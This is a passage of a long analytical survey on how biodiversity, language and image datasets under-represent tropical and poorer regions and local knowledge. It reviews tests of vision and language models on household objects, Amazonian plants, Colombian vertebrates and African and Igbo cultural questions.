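Biologists have a better starting point because a species record normally includes a place. The largest open collection is the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which gathers records from museums, research projects and the public. Hughes, Demirel and colleagues, in *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, counted 3.13 billion records there in July 2025. Birds made up 64% of these records, and one birdwatching project, eBird, supplied 48% of the total. Ten countries provide about 79% of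 GBIF's records, and the United States alone provides 37%.

Hughes and colleagues measured how much of the Earth these records cover by dividing it into squares five kilometres across. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of land squares with at least one record rose from 12% to 25%. Coverage rose from 44% to 95% in Japan and from 26% to almost 100% in South Korea. But 34 countries still had records in less than a quarter of their territory, and of these only North Korea had gained much over the decade. In the region that includes tropical Asia, and therefore Bali, coverage rose from 13% to 47%. In sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 19% to 37%, but the region's rank fell from fourth-worst to second-worst in the world.

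These percentages overstate coverage, because a square counts as covered even if its only record is of a single sparrow. More than a quarter of the squares with data have exactly one record, and half have five or fewer. The totals for other groups of species can also depend on a few enthusiasts. The United Kingdom provides 26% of all insect records, and nearly three-quarters of those come from three programmes on moths and butterflies.

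For plants, Hughes and colleagues also looked at the Botanical Information and Ecology Network, a database of 284 million records, of which only 56% passed all the accuracy checks. It has few records from tropical Southeast Asia and almost none from Central Asia or North Africa. Benin is an exception, with records in half of its squares because of national surveys. This suggests that a poor country can close much of the gap if somebody organises surveys.

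A more familiar source for machine learning is iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of wild species and others help identify them. It supplies more plant observations to GBIF than any other contributor, and researchers use its images to train classifiers. Mason, Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) found in *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* that 55.9% of its observations come from North America, including 45.4% from the United States. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share of observations is about 11 times its share of population, the same ratio used for images above.

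#### Wealth, visitors and unrecorded knowledge

High-income countries have roughly seven times as many biodiversity records per hectare as other countries. Chapman, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Biodiversity monitoring for a just planetary future*, warn that such data can entrench social and political inequities when governments and investors rely on them. *Unpacking social equity from biodiversity data*, UC Santa Barbara's account of their work, reports that the concentration in wealthy countries has grown over time. The researchers argue that collecting more data will not fix this by itself, because the records also reflect colonial history, armed conflict and the location of roads.

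Kozak, Erkinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, compared countries and found that the number of iNaturalist observations correlated strongly with the number of species a country has (above 0.7), but less so with income per person or years of schooling (below 0.5). They conclude that biodiversity matters more than economic development. However, they compared national totals, and large countries tend to have both more species and more room for observers. They acknowledge that simple correlations cannot separate such effects. The two findings are compatible, since a large tropical country can have more records than Denmark in total but far fewer per hectare.

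Records from poor countries may also come largely from visitors. In *Global impact of the COVID-19 lockdown on biodiversity data collection*, Roilo, Engler and Cord (2025) identified up to 30 of the most active eBird users in each of 40 countries and territories in spring 2019, then checked where the same people recorded birds during the 2020 lockdown. In each of the ten developed countries, at least 83% were still recording there. Many of those who had been recording in developing and least developed countries had stopped or were recording somewhere else, usually in a developed country.

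This suggests that many had been tourists or visiting researchers, if people generally spent the lockdown in the country where they lived. Strict orders to stay at home could explain some of the people who stopped, but not those who turned up abroad. So a photograph of a bird in Kenya may record nothing of what people there know about it. If a birdwatcher from Manchester took the photograph and named the bird from a field guide, it still adds to Kenya's total.

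A place with few records may still have many people who know it well. In 2024 Kozak and colleagues looked for marmots in two regions of Ukraine by interviewing residents and distributing a questionnaire, mostly through local Facebook groups and newspapers. Online platforms held records of marmots at 23 sites, while residents reported 95, of which 40 were new to the researchers. Personal interviews produced 43 of the reports, more than any other channel. A count of uploads can therefore miss most of what local people could tell a researcher. The difference is not always large, as the same approach found hamsters at only three sites, compared with two on the platforms.

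Datasets also omit knowledge that scientists already hold. In *Mobilisation of Data From Natural History Collections Can Increase the Quality*, Blades, Ronquillo and Hortal (2025) compared GBIF's records of one group of African dung beetles with those that a specialist had compiled from museum collections. After cleaning, GBIF's records covered 50 species and the specialist's covered 146, including all of GBIF's. From GBIF alone, the team could not estimate how complete the records were for any part of West Africa. With the museum records added, they could do so for 35 squares in the region, each 100 kilometres across. Museums already had the specimens but lacked the money and labour to put the records online.

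#### Gaps inside the north and the south

Scientists also study some parts of the tropics more than others. *Gaps in tropical science from unrepresentative distribution of sampling and citation* (2025) maps the field sites of 2,738 studies of natural habitats in the tropics. Moist broadleaf forests cover 29% of the area but have 68% of the sites. Dry forests, deserts, savannas and other grasslands cover 57% of the area but have 21% of the sites, and the gaps are worst in Africa. The paper sampled articles with a word such as "tropical" in the title. Desert researchers may be less likely to use such words, but other studies show the same pattern. A herder in the Sahel is therefore unlikely to live near a place that scientists have studied, even compared with other people in the tropics.

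Rich countries also have areas with few species records. Guery and Alard (2026), in *Identifying knowledge gaps in biodiversity data and their determinants*, analysed 2.4 million animal records from Nouvelle-Aquitaine, a region of south-western France. How easily observers could reach a place explained the gaps better than how interesting its wildlife was. Local funding and political decisions also affected the gaps.

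#### Insect sounds

Sound recordings follow much the same geography, and the rules for building a dataset can make coverage more uneven. Faiß, Ghani and Stowell (2025) assembled *InsectSet459*, a dataset of 26,399 recordings of 459 species of cicadas, grasshoppers and crickets, mainly from iNaturalist and the sound archive xeno-canto. They say that the recordings are heavily weighted towards Europe and North America, and that there are far too few from the tropics, where insects are much more diverse.

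The dataset includes only species with at least ten separate recordings, to give a classifier enough variety to learn from. This rule is sensible for training, but it excludes species from places where few people make recordings. A cricket that every child in a village can name by its song will be absent if only nine recordings of it exist. About half of the remaining species have fewer than 25 recordings, while the most recorded have more than 500.

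More microphones would solve only part of this problem. Scientists have never described the calls of many tropical insects, so an uploaded recording might have no species name. Local people may have a name for the insect, but a dataset organised by scientific species has no place for that name.

### Texts

Text records more of the uses and meanings that a photograph leaves out, so the languages it is written in matter. Developers of language models take much of their text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In 2025, roughly two-fifths of its pages were in English and about 0.2% were in Hindi, which some 600 million people speak. Hindi speakers are about 7% of the world's population, so the ratio of their share of pages to their share of people is about 0.03, far lower than Africa's ratio for images.

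The shares are less reliable for small languages. The program that labels Common Crawl's pages by language recognises about 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. It cannot correctly label a page in any other language, and may assign it to a related one. Many languages also have hardly any web pages to count.

In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte estimated how much medicinal knowledge depends on individual languages. They gathered published studies of medicinal plants from North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea, covering 3,597 plant species and 236 Indigenous languages. They counted each combination of a plant and a type of ailment as one use. Of the 12,495 uses, more than 75% were recorded in only one language. Most of the languages with these unique uses were threatened, but most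 of the plants were not. They conclude that losing languages endangers this knowledge more than losing species does.

The 75% figure probably overestimates the share of remedies that only one community knows. If an ethnobotanist recorded a remedy in one village and nobody interviewed the neighbours, the remedy looks unique even if the neighbours use it too. But the true figure would have to be far lower to change the conclusion. Some of these remedies may also have reached language models, because the data came from published work, some of it in English. A model may have learned a remedy from a botanist's article without being trained on any text in the language of the people who use it.

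Academic articles may therefore be one of the main written sources of local knowledge for models. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, built a system to find where such articles mention Indigenous knowledge. They first worked with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic on a list of nine subject areas, such as food, land, health and governance. The discussions began at a workshop on musk oxen in Cambridge Bay in January 2024 and continued until December 2025. The Inuit participants defined terms in their own way, so the list did not simply follow Western scientific categories.

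The team then ran three kinds of language software over 417 articles and reports on the Arctic, about 31,000 pages. The first program picked out more than 100,000 names of people, organisations, places and types of knowledge. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities checked a fifth of these and accepted 95%. The second compared the meaning of sentences with sets of sample terms to find passages about matters such as rights or the role of a community in the research, and found more than 6,500 matches. Three experts checked 105 of them and judged that 65% were in the right category and 78% would be useful to communities. The third program extracted details such as conservation strategies and Inuit laws, though it sometimes invented connections or attributed them wrongly.

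Azin and colleagues describe these results as highly accurate, a description that fits the search for names better than the search for meaning. The checks covered only what the software had found, so they measure its precision but not its recall. The team also chose documents that were already about the Arctic and Indigenous knowledge, so the totals do not measure what share of scientific literature contains such knowledge.

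A report can also use the listed terms "Elders", "country food" and "wildlife management" without recording anything an Elder knows about musk oxen. The Inuit partners were especially concerned with how researchers portray them, so the team designed part of the search to distinguish passages in which communities contribute knowledge from those that only describe what happens to them. So far, researchers who work with the communities have checked the results, and the team plans to have community members judge them in the next phase.

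## Tests of image recognition in under-recorded regions

Researchers have most often tested models on under-recorded places using pictures of household objects, because photographers had already taken such pictures in rich and poor homes around the world. Tests on tropical plants and animals are rarer. They are also harder to interpret, because a rainforest has a great many species and many of them look alike.

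### Household objects

Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish non-profit Gapminder, collects photographs of everyday things and the income of the family that owns them. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used these photographs to test six recognition systems, including cloud services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object and came from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system gave five answers per picture, and human judges decided whether any matched the label.

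All six image-recognition systems tested by DeVries and colleagues were less accurate on images from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Amazon's system was about 15 percentage points more accurate in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems misidentified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food. DeVries and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to differences in how objects look and to familiar objects appearing in unfamiliar settings, such as a toothbrush in a house without a bathroom.

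The labels explain part of this gap. Dollar Street sorts pictures partly by purpose, so a clay pot that keeps food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to name the object in each picture. The name did not match the label in about 38% of cases, though this figure is only as reliable as the models. They then tested CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. Replacing names such as "bed" with functions such as "object that provides a place to sleep" reduced the gap between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 percentage points. Reviewers in seven countries approved 90% of the function descriptions they checked.

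Better models have not clearly narrowed the gap between rich and poor homes. *STAMP* (2026) tests a method for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar images, using 1,600 from Dollar Street. The models it ranks highest do better at every income level, but they gain more percentage points in richer homes. For example, if a new model raised accuracy by a tenth at every income level, from 50% to 55% in poor homes and from 80% to 88% in rich ones, the gap would grow from 30 percentage points to 33. The sample covers homes with monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it leaves out the very poor homes where the 2019 systems did worst.

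The same results bear on a dispute about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray argue that benchmark scores do not reliably show how a model will do in a new place, and that only a test in the actual setting can. Their case, summarised in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, rests on examples rather than a new experiment. In the *STAMP* comparison, however, the models ranked in much the same order on ImageNet as on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A benchmark may therefore be a good guide to which of two models to choose, even if it poorly predicts how often that model will be wrong in a particular village.

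### Tropical plants

PlantCLEF is a contest in which research teams train programs on a shared set of plant images, and the organisers score the programs on photographs that experts have identified. In 2018 its 10,000 species came mostly from Europe and North America. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2018) reports that the best system named 84% of a set of difficult plants correctly and beat five of the nine French botanists who took the same test.

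For 2019 the organisers chose 10,000 species from the Guianas and the northern Brazilian Amazon. Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2019), in *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019*, give results for 26 systems on 742 plants. Each system returned a ranked list of species for each plant. One of the measures was the mean reciprocal rank,

MRR = (1/Q) Σ 1/rank_q,

where Q is the number of plants and rank_q is the position of the right species on the list for plant q. A right answer in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2, and in tenth place 1/10. The best system scored 0.298. Böhlen, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *From images in the wild to video-informed image classification*, compare this with scores of 0.8 to 0.9 in earlier rounds, and conclude that such methods are sensitive to where the species grow.

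That conclusion is tentative because the number of training images also fell. The table shows the share of plants that people and programs named correctly on the first attempt, counting only the plants that the botanists also saw (75 in 2018 and 117 in 2019).

| | 2018, mostly temperate species | 2019, tropical species |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per species | about 145 | about 43 |
| Best botanist | 96% | 67.5% |
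| Median botanist | 80% | 37.6% |
| Best system in the contest | 84% | 31.6% |
| Best system after a late correction | – | 41% |

The botanists' scores help to separate the two effects, because botanists do not learn from thousands of internet images. Their median score fell by 42 points, and the best system's corrected score fell by 43. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from how hard the plants are to identify from photographs. Tropical forests have more species in the same area, and a photograph cannot show the smell of a leaf or the feel of bark. But thin records probably also lowered the botanists' scores, since they had fewer books and pressed specimens to learn from. The group of botanists also changed between the two years, and it had only five members in 2019. The contest did not test anyone who knows these plants from using them.

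When Goëau and colleagues combined the three best teams' systems from the 2019 contest, the right species tended to rank higher the more training images it had. Image quality also mattered. Search engines often returned the same picture for several species, for example from a Wikipedia page that lists a whole genus but illustrates only a few of its members. Where such duplicates made up more than a fifth of a species' images, results were worse, even for species with up to 200 images.

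The late correction concerned a Czech team that had added 238,009 images from GBIF, mostly scans of pressed plants in herbaria. A formatting mistake had reduced its official score to 8.5%. With the mistake fixed, the system reached 41% and overtook three of the five botanists. The organisers think the added images account for most of its lead over the other systems. But the team submitted no version without them, and it had also started from a model trained on the 2018 plants, so either choice could have helped. Testing the effect of region alone would require equal numbers of equally good images per species from both regions.

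### Vertebrates in Colombia

In May 2026, Sembrandopaz, a community conservation group in northern Colombia, had thousands of pictures from automatic cameras to sort and used ChatGPT for a first identification. The group works in dry forest where armed conflict had interrupted ecological research. For one small mammal, which was an opossum, ChatGPT suggested a relative of the raccoon that lives from Mexico to Panama but not in Colombia.

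In a follow-up test, Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, asked GPT-5.2, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model, to identify vertebrates in 10,000 iNaturalist photographs. All the species occur in Colombia, but the photographs could have been taken anywhere. The prompt stated that the animal was seen in Colombia and required the model to name a family, genus and species every time, even when unsure.

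GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 9.5% of the photographs. The table shows the result for each group of 2,000 photographs and a statistical estimate for poorly recorded species, meaning those with fewer photographs on iNaturalist than about 90% of the species in their group.

| Group | Exact species named | Estimate for poorly recorded species |
|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Fishes | 4.0% | 9.6% |
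| Birds | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| Mammals | 17.2% | 41.0% |
| Reptiles | 18.9% | 10.8% |

If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, the second column should be lower than the first, but it is higher in four of the five groups. The estimates come from curves that give more weight to answers the model labelled as confident, so they are hard to compare with the plain shares, which are safer to rely on.

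To separate the effect of few photographs from the effect of a recent scientific name, Paez Salamanca fitted the model

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁r + β₂d + β₃rd,

where P is the chance of a correct answer, r the logarithm of the number of photographs of the species worldwide, and d the year in which scientists first described it, both rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. For mammals, one more unit of r roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer, and one more unit of d cut them by about 70%. More photographs went with better results in every group except amphibians, where the effect was too weak to tell from chance. The year of description made a clear difference only for mammals and reptiles.

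The number of photographs cannot be the whole explanation, because the model recognised birds less often than reptiles even though birds are by far the best-recorded animals in the world. Some mistakes were also more serious than others. In a typical mammal family, 31% of the wrong answers named the right family. In a typical fish family, only 2% did, and 19% named an animal that was not a fish. The model labelled 84% of its answers as medium confidence and only 1.5% as high, so the medium label does not help anyone choose which pictures to check.

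A ranger would see a different accuracy from the study's 9.5%, because the sampling gave every genus within an order an equal chance, so obscure animals appeared far more often than they do in the field, and because a real user could accept "some kind of opossum" as an answer. The study also has no comparison group, such as Canadian species, so it cannot establish whether the model does worse on Colombian animals than on northern ones. It does show that, for most groups of animals, species with few photographs online are harder for such a model to name. Tests with models from Anthropic and Google gave a similar pattern.

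### Plants across North American borders

*DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a study of western North America, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers assembled almost 7.5 million iNaturalist photographs of about 7,600 plant species, from Alaska to the southern tip of Baja California. They divided the collection in several ways, including by state, by how much people had altered the land, and by the photographer's experience. In each case, they trained a model on one part and tested it on new photographs from both that part and another.

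They then compared the loss of accuracy with how much the frequencies of species differed between the two parts. For this they used the Jensen-Shannon distance,

D = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of species i in the two parts. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the parts have nothing in common. The table shows some of the results for a model trained in California, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

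| Tested in | Change, every photograph counting equally | Change, every species counting equally | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baja California | −10.3 | +5.9 | 0.60 |
| Nevada | −14.2 | −0.2 | 0.76 |
| Sonora | −26.1 | +2.9 | 0.87 |
| British Columbia | −29.1 | −15.2 | 0.79 |
| Baja California Sur | −39.9 | −10.1 | 0.88 |

Accuracy loss and distance measure different things, so a loss is not small just because its number is lower than the distance. Sierra and colleagues call it encouraging that the loss was smaller than the distance in every comparison (29 points against 0.79 for British Columbia, for example), but nothing implies that a distance of 0.79 should lower accuracy by 79 points.

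The middle column, which counts every species equally, is better evidence for optimism. By this measure, the Californian model does about as well in Nevada and Sonora as in California. This suggests that the model can still recognize a species across the border, and that much of the drop in performance occurs because species that are rare in California are common elsewhere. However, species that grow on both sides are probably also widespread and well photographed, which inflates the result.

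Photographs taken near roads and towns can help a model identify species in the wilderness. In another comparison, a model trained on photographs from land that people had heavily altered did better in the wilderness than one trained on wilderness photographs, because it had about fifty times as many to learn from. It did worse on the rarest species, identifying 11% of them, compared with 18% for the model trained on wilderness photographs.

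These findings probably don't apply to models trained in temperate countries and used in the tropics. The study area has no tropical rainforest, and the tests included only species in the model's training data. They therefore left out plants that grow in Sonora but not in California, so the model's errors on those plants were not counted. Nearly every plant in the Amazon would be new to a model trained in California. The results may apply better to a model built in one tropical country and used in a neighbouring one that shares many of its species. Sierra and colleagues advise anyone working where data are sparse to check a model against pictures that experts have collected.

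### Paying for pictures from every region

The most direct way to fill gaps in image datasets is to pay people to take the missing pictures. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) hired more than 4,500 people through the data company Appen to photograph 40 kinds of object. The dataset has 61,940 images, spread almost evenly across Africa, the Americas south of the United States, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. CLIP recognised 85.8% of the European images and 78.7% of the African ones. For fences, it recognised 88% and 60%.

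The team tested whether such pictures improve a model by training one version on 38,353 ImageNet images and another in which GeoDE images replaced more than three-quarters of them. Both versions used the same number of images, so any gain came from the kind of picture. On new GeoDE images, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, so the gap between them fell from 7.2 points to 3.3.

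Some of that gain came from training and testing on pictures collected in the same way. On Dollar Street, which has pictures by other photographers, average accuracy over 13 objects rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins, from 89% to 85% for stoves and from 80% to 78% for medicine. The instructions defined a stove as an electric, gas or induction surface, which may have discouraged people from sending pictures of the charcoal and wood stoves common in poorer homes.

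Training on Dollar Street itself also helps. MLCommons, an industry group that distributes the collection, reports a 50% improvement for objects from lower-income households. According to IEEE Spectrum, models had recognised such objects as little as 20% of the time. If the improvement is relative, 20% becomes 30%, and models would still fail to recognise most of the objects.

GeoDE's images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, 100 photographs of each of the 10,000 species in the Amazonian plant contest would cost more than $1 million. Photographs of rare forest trees would probably cost more per image, because the trees are much harder to find than household objects such as stoves.

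### Captions in other languages

Developers who gather captioned pictures from the web usually filter out those whose captions don't seem to fit the picture well. The filter tends to favour English, so it discards many pictures from under-recorded places. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated all the captions in a large collection into English before filtering, so that more pictures with non-English captions could pass, and then trained CLIP on the best 30%. Compared with training on the best 30% of the untranslated collection, accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for African images, the largest gain of any region, and no region lost accuracy. The main extra cost is translating the collection, which is far cheaper per image than hiring photographers.

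*No Filter* (2024) found that keeping only English captions improved results on the standard, largely western benchmarks but hurt recognition of things in poorer homes and outside the West. Developers who look only at the standard scores might therefore discard captions in other languages. Training first on the unfiltered global collection and then fine-tuning on English captions kept much of the benefit of the global data without lowering the standard scores.

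However, training on global data instead of English data raised accuracy on Dollar Street only from 48.5% to 50.0%. The method also cannot help with anything that nobody has put online.

### Favouring rare species

Reweighting makes rare examples count for more during training. It needs no new pictures, but improving recognition of rare species can worsen recognition of common ones. Sierra and colleagues tried a simple form of it by using at most 300 photographs of each plant species. The share of photographs the model recognised rose from 24.7% to 26.6% for rare species but fell from 70.9% to 55.0% for the most common ones. That trade-off might be acceptable to a ranger looking for an endangered orchid, but probably not to a farmer who wants to identify weeds.

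A gentler method keeps all the images and gives more weight to mistakes on rare species. In *Introducing TropiCam-AI*, Zampetti, Santini and colleagues (2026) considered three formulas for the weight of a species with f training images: 1/f, 1/√f and 1/log(f + 1). The most common species in their data, a Central American spider monkey, had 23,590 images, and the rarest, Goeldi's monkey, had six. A mistake on a Goeldi's monkey therefore counts about 3,900 times as much as one on the spider monkey under the first formula, 63 times as much under the second and 5 times as much under the third. Very large weights can make training unstable, so the researchers let an automatic search choose among the three formulas and no weighting. Even so, the finished program could usually identify a Goeldi's monkey only as a primate.

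### Telling a model where it is

Since most species live in only a few places, a model should be able to use a picture's location to rule out species that don't live there. In *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring*, Azuh Mensah, Mand and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to link each species' appearance with the coordinates where people had photographed it. They also wanted users to be able to delete the parts of the model they didn't need for their own region, so that it would run on cheap equipment.

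The location training raised accuracy on iNaturalist pictures from 60.8% to 64.6%. On pictures from wildlife cameras, accuracy rose slightly, from 69.1% to 70.9%, when the test data resembled the training data, but fell from 67.7% to 63.2% when the test data differed. The model had probably learned to associate certain animals with the places in its training data, and then applied those associations elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for under-recorded regions, because they supply the least training data.

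A simple list of the species that occur in a country avoids this problem if it is complete. The Colombian group could have used such a list to rule out the raccoon's relative. A list does not help with an animal that scientists have not yet recorded in the area, even if local hunters know it.

### A classifier for one region

Zampetti and colleagues built TropiCam-AI, a program that recognises monkeys, sloths, birds and other animals in pictures from treetop cameras in Central and South America. The team, led from Madrid and Rome, gathered about 243,000 pictures, some from iNaturalist and the rest from projects in Brazil, Peru, Costa Rica and French Guiana. The program covers 84 categories, mostly single species.

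The program was right 90.7% of the time when it had to give its most specific answer. The team then let it give a broader answer when no species scored at least 0.75. In those cases, the program added up the scores of all the species in each genus, then in each family, and so on, until a group reached 0.75. In one picture that showed little more than a tail, the black spider monkey scored 0.64 but its family reached 0.83, so the program named the family. Allowing broader answers raised accuracy to 95.0%, partly because an answer such as "spider monkey family" counted as correct. Such an answer is useful for sorting pictures but not for counting a threatened species.

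Those figures are for pictures from the same camera projects as the training pictures. On 1,880 pictures from a separate survey in the Brazilian Amazon, the program found 83.7% of the animals. The survey used different methods, but the training pictures also covered that area, so nobody yet knows how well the program works in other places, such as Ecuador.

When the team added iNaturalist photographs from elsewhere for 50 kinds of animal, results improved for 21, stayed the same for 16 and got worse for 13, in one case by 22 points. People usually photograph an animal when they can see it well, whereas a camera in a tree often captures only part of it, in the dark. The team therefore kept the extra photographs only for the animals whose results improved.

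TropiCam-AI is free and runs on a user's own computer without any programming, but building it required years of fieldwork at nine sites and experts to identify the animals. A region without such projects has no labelled images to pool. Where such projects exist, the results suggest that a modest local collection can improve identification more than a much larger general one.

### What a species name leaves out

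The species tests above score only scientific names, so they don't measure whether a model can identify how people use a plant. Researchers have studied use directly for household objects, which can have several uses. For example, Nwatu and colleagues describe charcoal being used as cooking fuel in a home in Togo and to clean teeth in one in Malawi. They also looked for 100 uncommon objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots, in the category lists of well-known datasets. The 1,000-category version of ImageNet had 8 of them. Although GeoDE's images are spread evenly over the world, it had none, because its makers chose objects they could find in every region.

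Evidence that people use a plant may look like an error in an image dataset. When the PlantCLEF organisers searched the web for the Latin names of Amazonian plants, the results included pictures of medicines, food and handmade objects. Goëau and colleagues count these among the "non-plant images", and two teams used software to remove such images before training. One team found that removing them made no difference to its accuracy.

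Removing these pictures was reasonable for a contest about species names, since a picture of a medicine bottle does not help a program recognise a leaf. But some of them may have shown what people make from the plant, which the contest had no label for. Böhlen and Sujarwo's Bali dataset includes pictures of plants ready for sale at markets, but files them under the plant's name, together with pictures of its leaves and bark. To test whether a model can identify palms that are ready for tapping, researchers would need pictures of palms at different stages and a tapper to identify the ready ones.

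## Tests of what language models know of local practice

Testers can ask a language model what a plant is used for, which species labels don't record. Researchers usually test this knowledge with question-and-answer benchmarks. Scores depend heavily on who wrote the questions and on whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own.

### Where the questions come from

Exams are a convenient source of questions because they come with answers. *AgriEval* (2025), a Chinese farming benchmark, has 14,697 multiple-choice questions and 2,167 that need a written answer, all from college and professional exams. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a Persian benchmark, includes questions on medicinal plants from exams and from public questions on the website of the Iranian Association of Traditional Medicine. A model can do well on such questions by learning what colleges teach, but farmers and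 healers know many things that exams don't cover.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a set of 114 test questions that agronomists compiled while working on advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The agronomists chose some questions themselves, took the others from 28,896 that users had sent in, and wrote the reference answers. The set can therefore show whether a model's answers agree with those of agronomists, but not whether they reflect what farmers know.

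In *Benchmarking LLMs on African Livestock Knowledge*, the Nigerian veterinary student fatika (2026) tried to test local practice itself by putting 420 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The questions covered local breeds, feed, diseases and ethnoveterinary practice, the traditional ways of recognising and treating sick animals. The model answered 43% fully correctly. It called the White Fulani, Nigeria's most common type of cattle, a beef breed, although people also keep it for milk. When asked how a Fulani herdsman recognises trypanosomiasis, a disease spread by tsetse flies, before any laboratory test, it listed signs from Western textbooks. The expected answer was a staring coat, watery eyes and a particular change in gait.

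The student marked all the answers alone, according to *LLM evals on African livestock knowledge*, another post about the project. Many questions came from veterinary courses and published studies, so the 43% probably includes things any well-read vet would know. Llama 3.1 8B is also a poor guide to what better models can do. *African livestock AI evals*, a request for funding, lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the next models to test, but the last two, like Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

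### Picking an answer and producing one

Multiple choice is easy to mark, but models can pick the right answer without knowing it. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest, its score will be about

s = k + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 78% then means that the model answers about 71% of the questions correctly without guessing. If it can rule out two wrong options whenever it guesses, the last term becomes (1 − k)/2, and k falls to 56%.

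*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on English questions about African cultures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, scored 78% when it could choose from options and 38% when it could not. Even if half its guesses among the options had been right, it would have scored about 56% without them, so lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole drop. Some of it may arise because recalling a name is harder than recognising it, as it is for people. Six smaller 2025 models from Google and Alibaba scored between 50% and 59% with options and between 9% and 24% without.

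The dataset has about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 languages from 12 countries. A later version covers 16 languages and 13 countries, according to *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), a report by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the work. Native speakers living in these countries supplied pictures, wrote the questions and wrong answers, and recorded them aloud. The examples include a traditional dish, a beaded garment and a Ugandan snack brand. Much of the test therefore has little to do with ecology.

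*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo of Nigeria and found an even wider gap between the two formats. The researchers wrote 296 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as food, funerals and proverbs. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. The wrong options include Western customs, the customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa. The researchers also put 59 of the questions to eight models without options and asked for an explanation of two to four sentences.

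On those 59 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, picked the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other models, including several of Meta's Llama models and one trained for African languages, gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. A single linguist marked all the explanations and judged 93% of those in English to be mainly invented. Explaining a custom is harder than naming it, and a more lenient marker might have found a smaller gap, but leniency alone would hardly change the 93% figure.

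Many teams save money by having another model mark the answers. Uzor and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and measured its agreement with the linguist by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini's marks were too high. Tonja and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers in their test. This carried less risk because the model could compare each answer with one written by a native speaker, and native speakers who rated a sample found broadly the same pattern.

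### English, African languages and speech

A model that fails a question in Igbo may not know the custom or may not understand the language. Uzor and colleagues compared models' answers to the same questions in both languages. For six of the eight models, the cultural accuracy of the explanations did not differ significantly between languages, and the team concludes that the models had not learned Igbo culture in any language. However, every model except Gemini averaged about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 2, so most scores had little room to fall.

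The multiple-choice scores had more room to fall, and language clearly affected them. Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, dropped from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo. Gemini's explanation scores, however, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. Gemini may have learned some customs from Igbo texts, but the test cannot show whether it did.

Tonja and colleagues used simpler tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, to separate the effects of language and culture. On that task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 percentage points lower in African languages than in English, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B scored 47 points lower. On the multiple-choice cultural questions, the gaps were 2 and 18 points. The researchers conclude that language is the main limitation. That seems right for the small models, but Gemini mainly lacked knowledge, since it got most of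 the cultural questions wrong in English when it had no options to choose from.

Speech matters because many African languages are mostly spoken. When the team asked its questions aloud in these languages, without answer options, the small models scored between 2% and 5%. The Qwen models identified the spoken language correctly only 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 96% for Gemini. Even a model trained on detailed information about cattle would be of little use to a herder if it couldn't recognize the language the herder spoke.

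### Tibetan medicine and its neighbours

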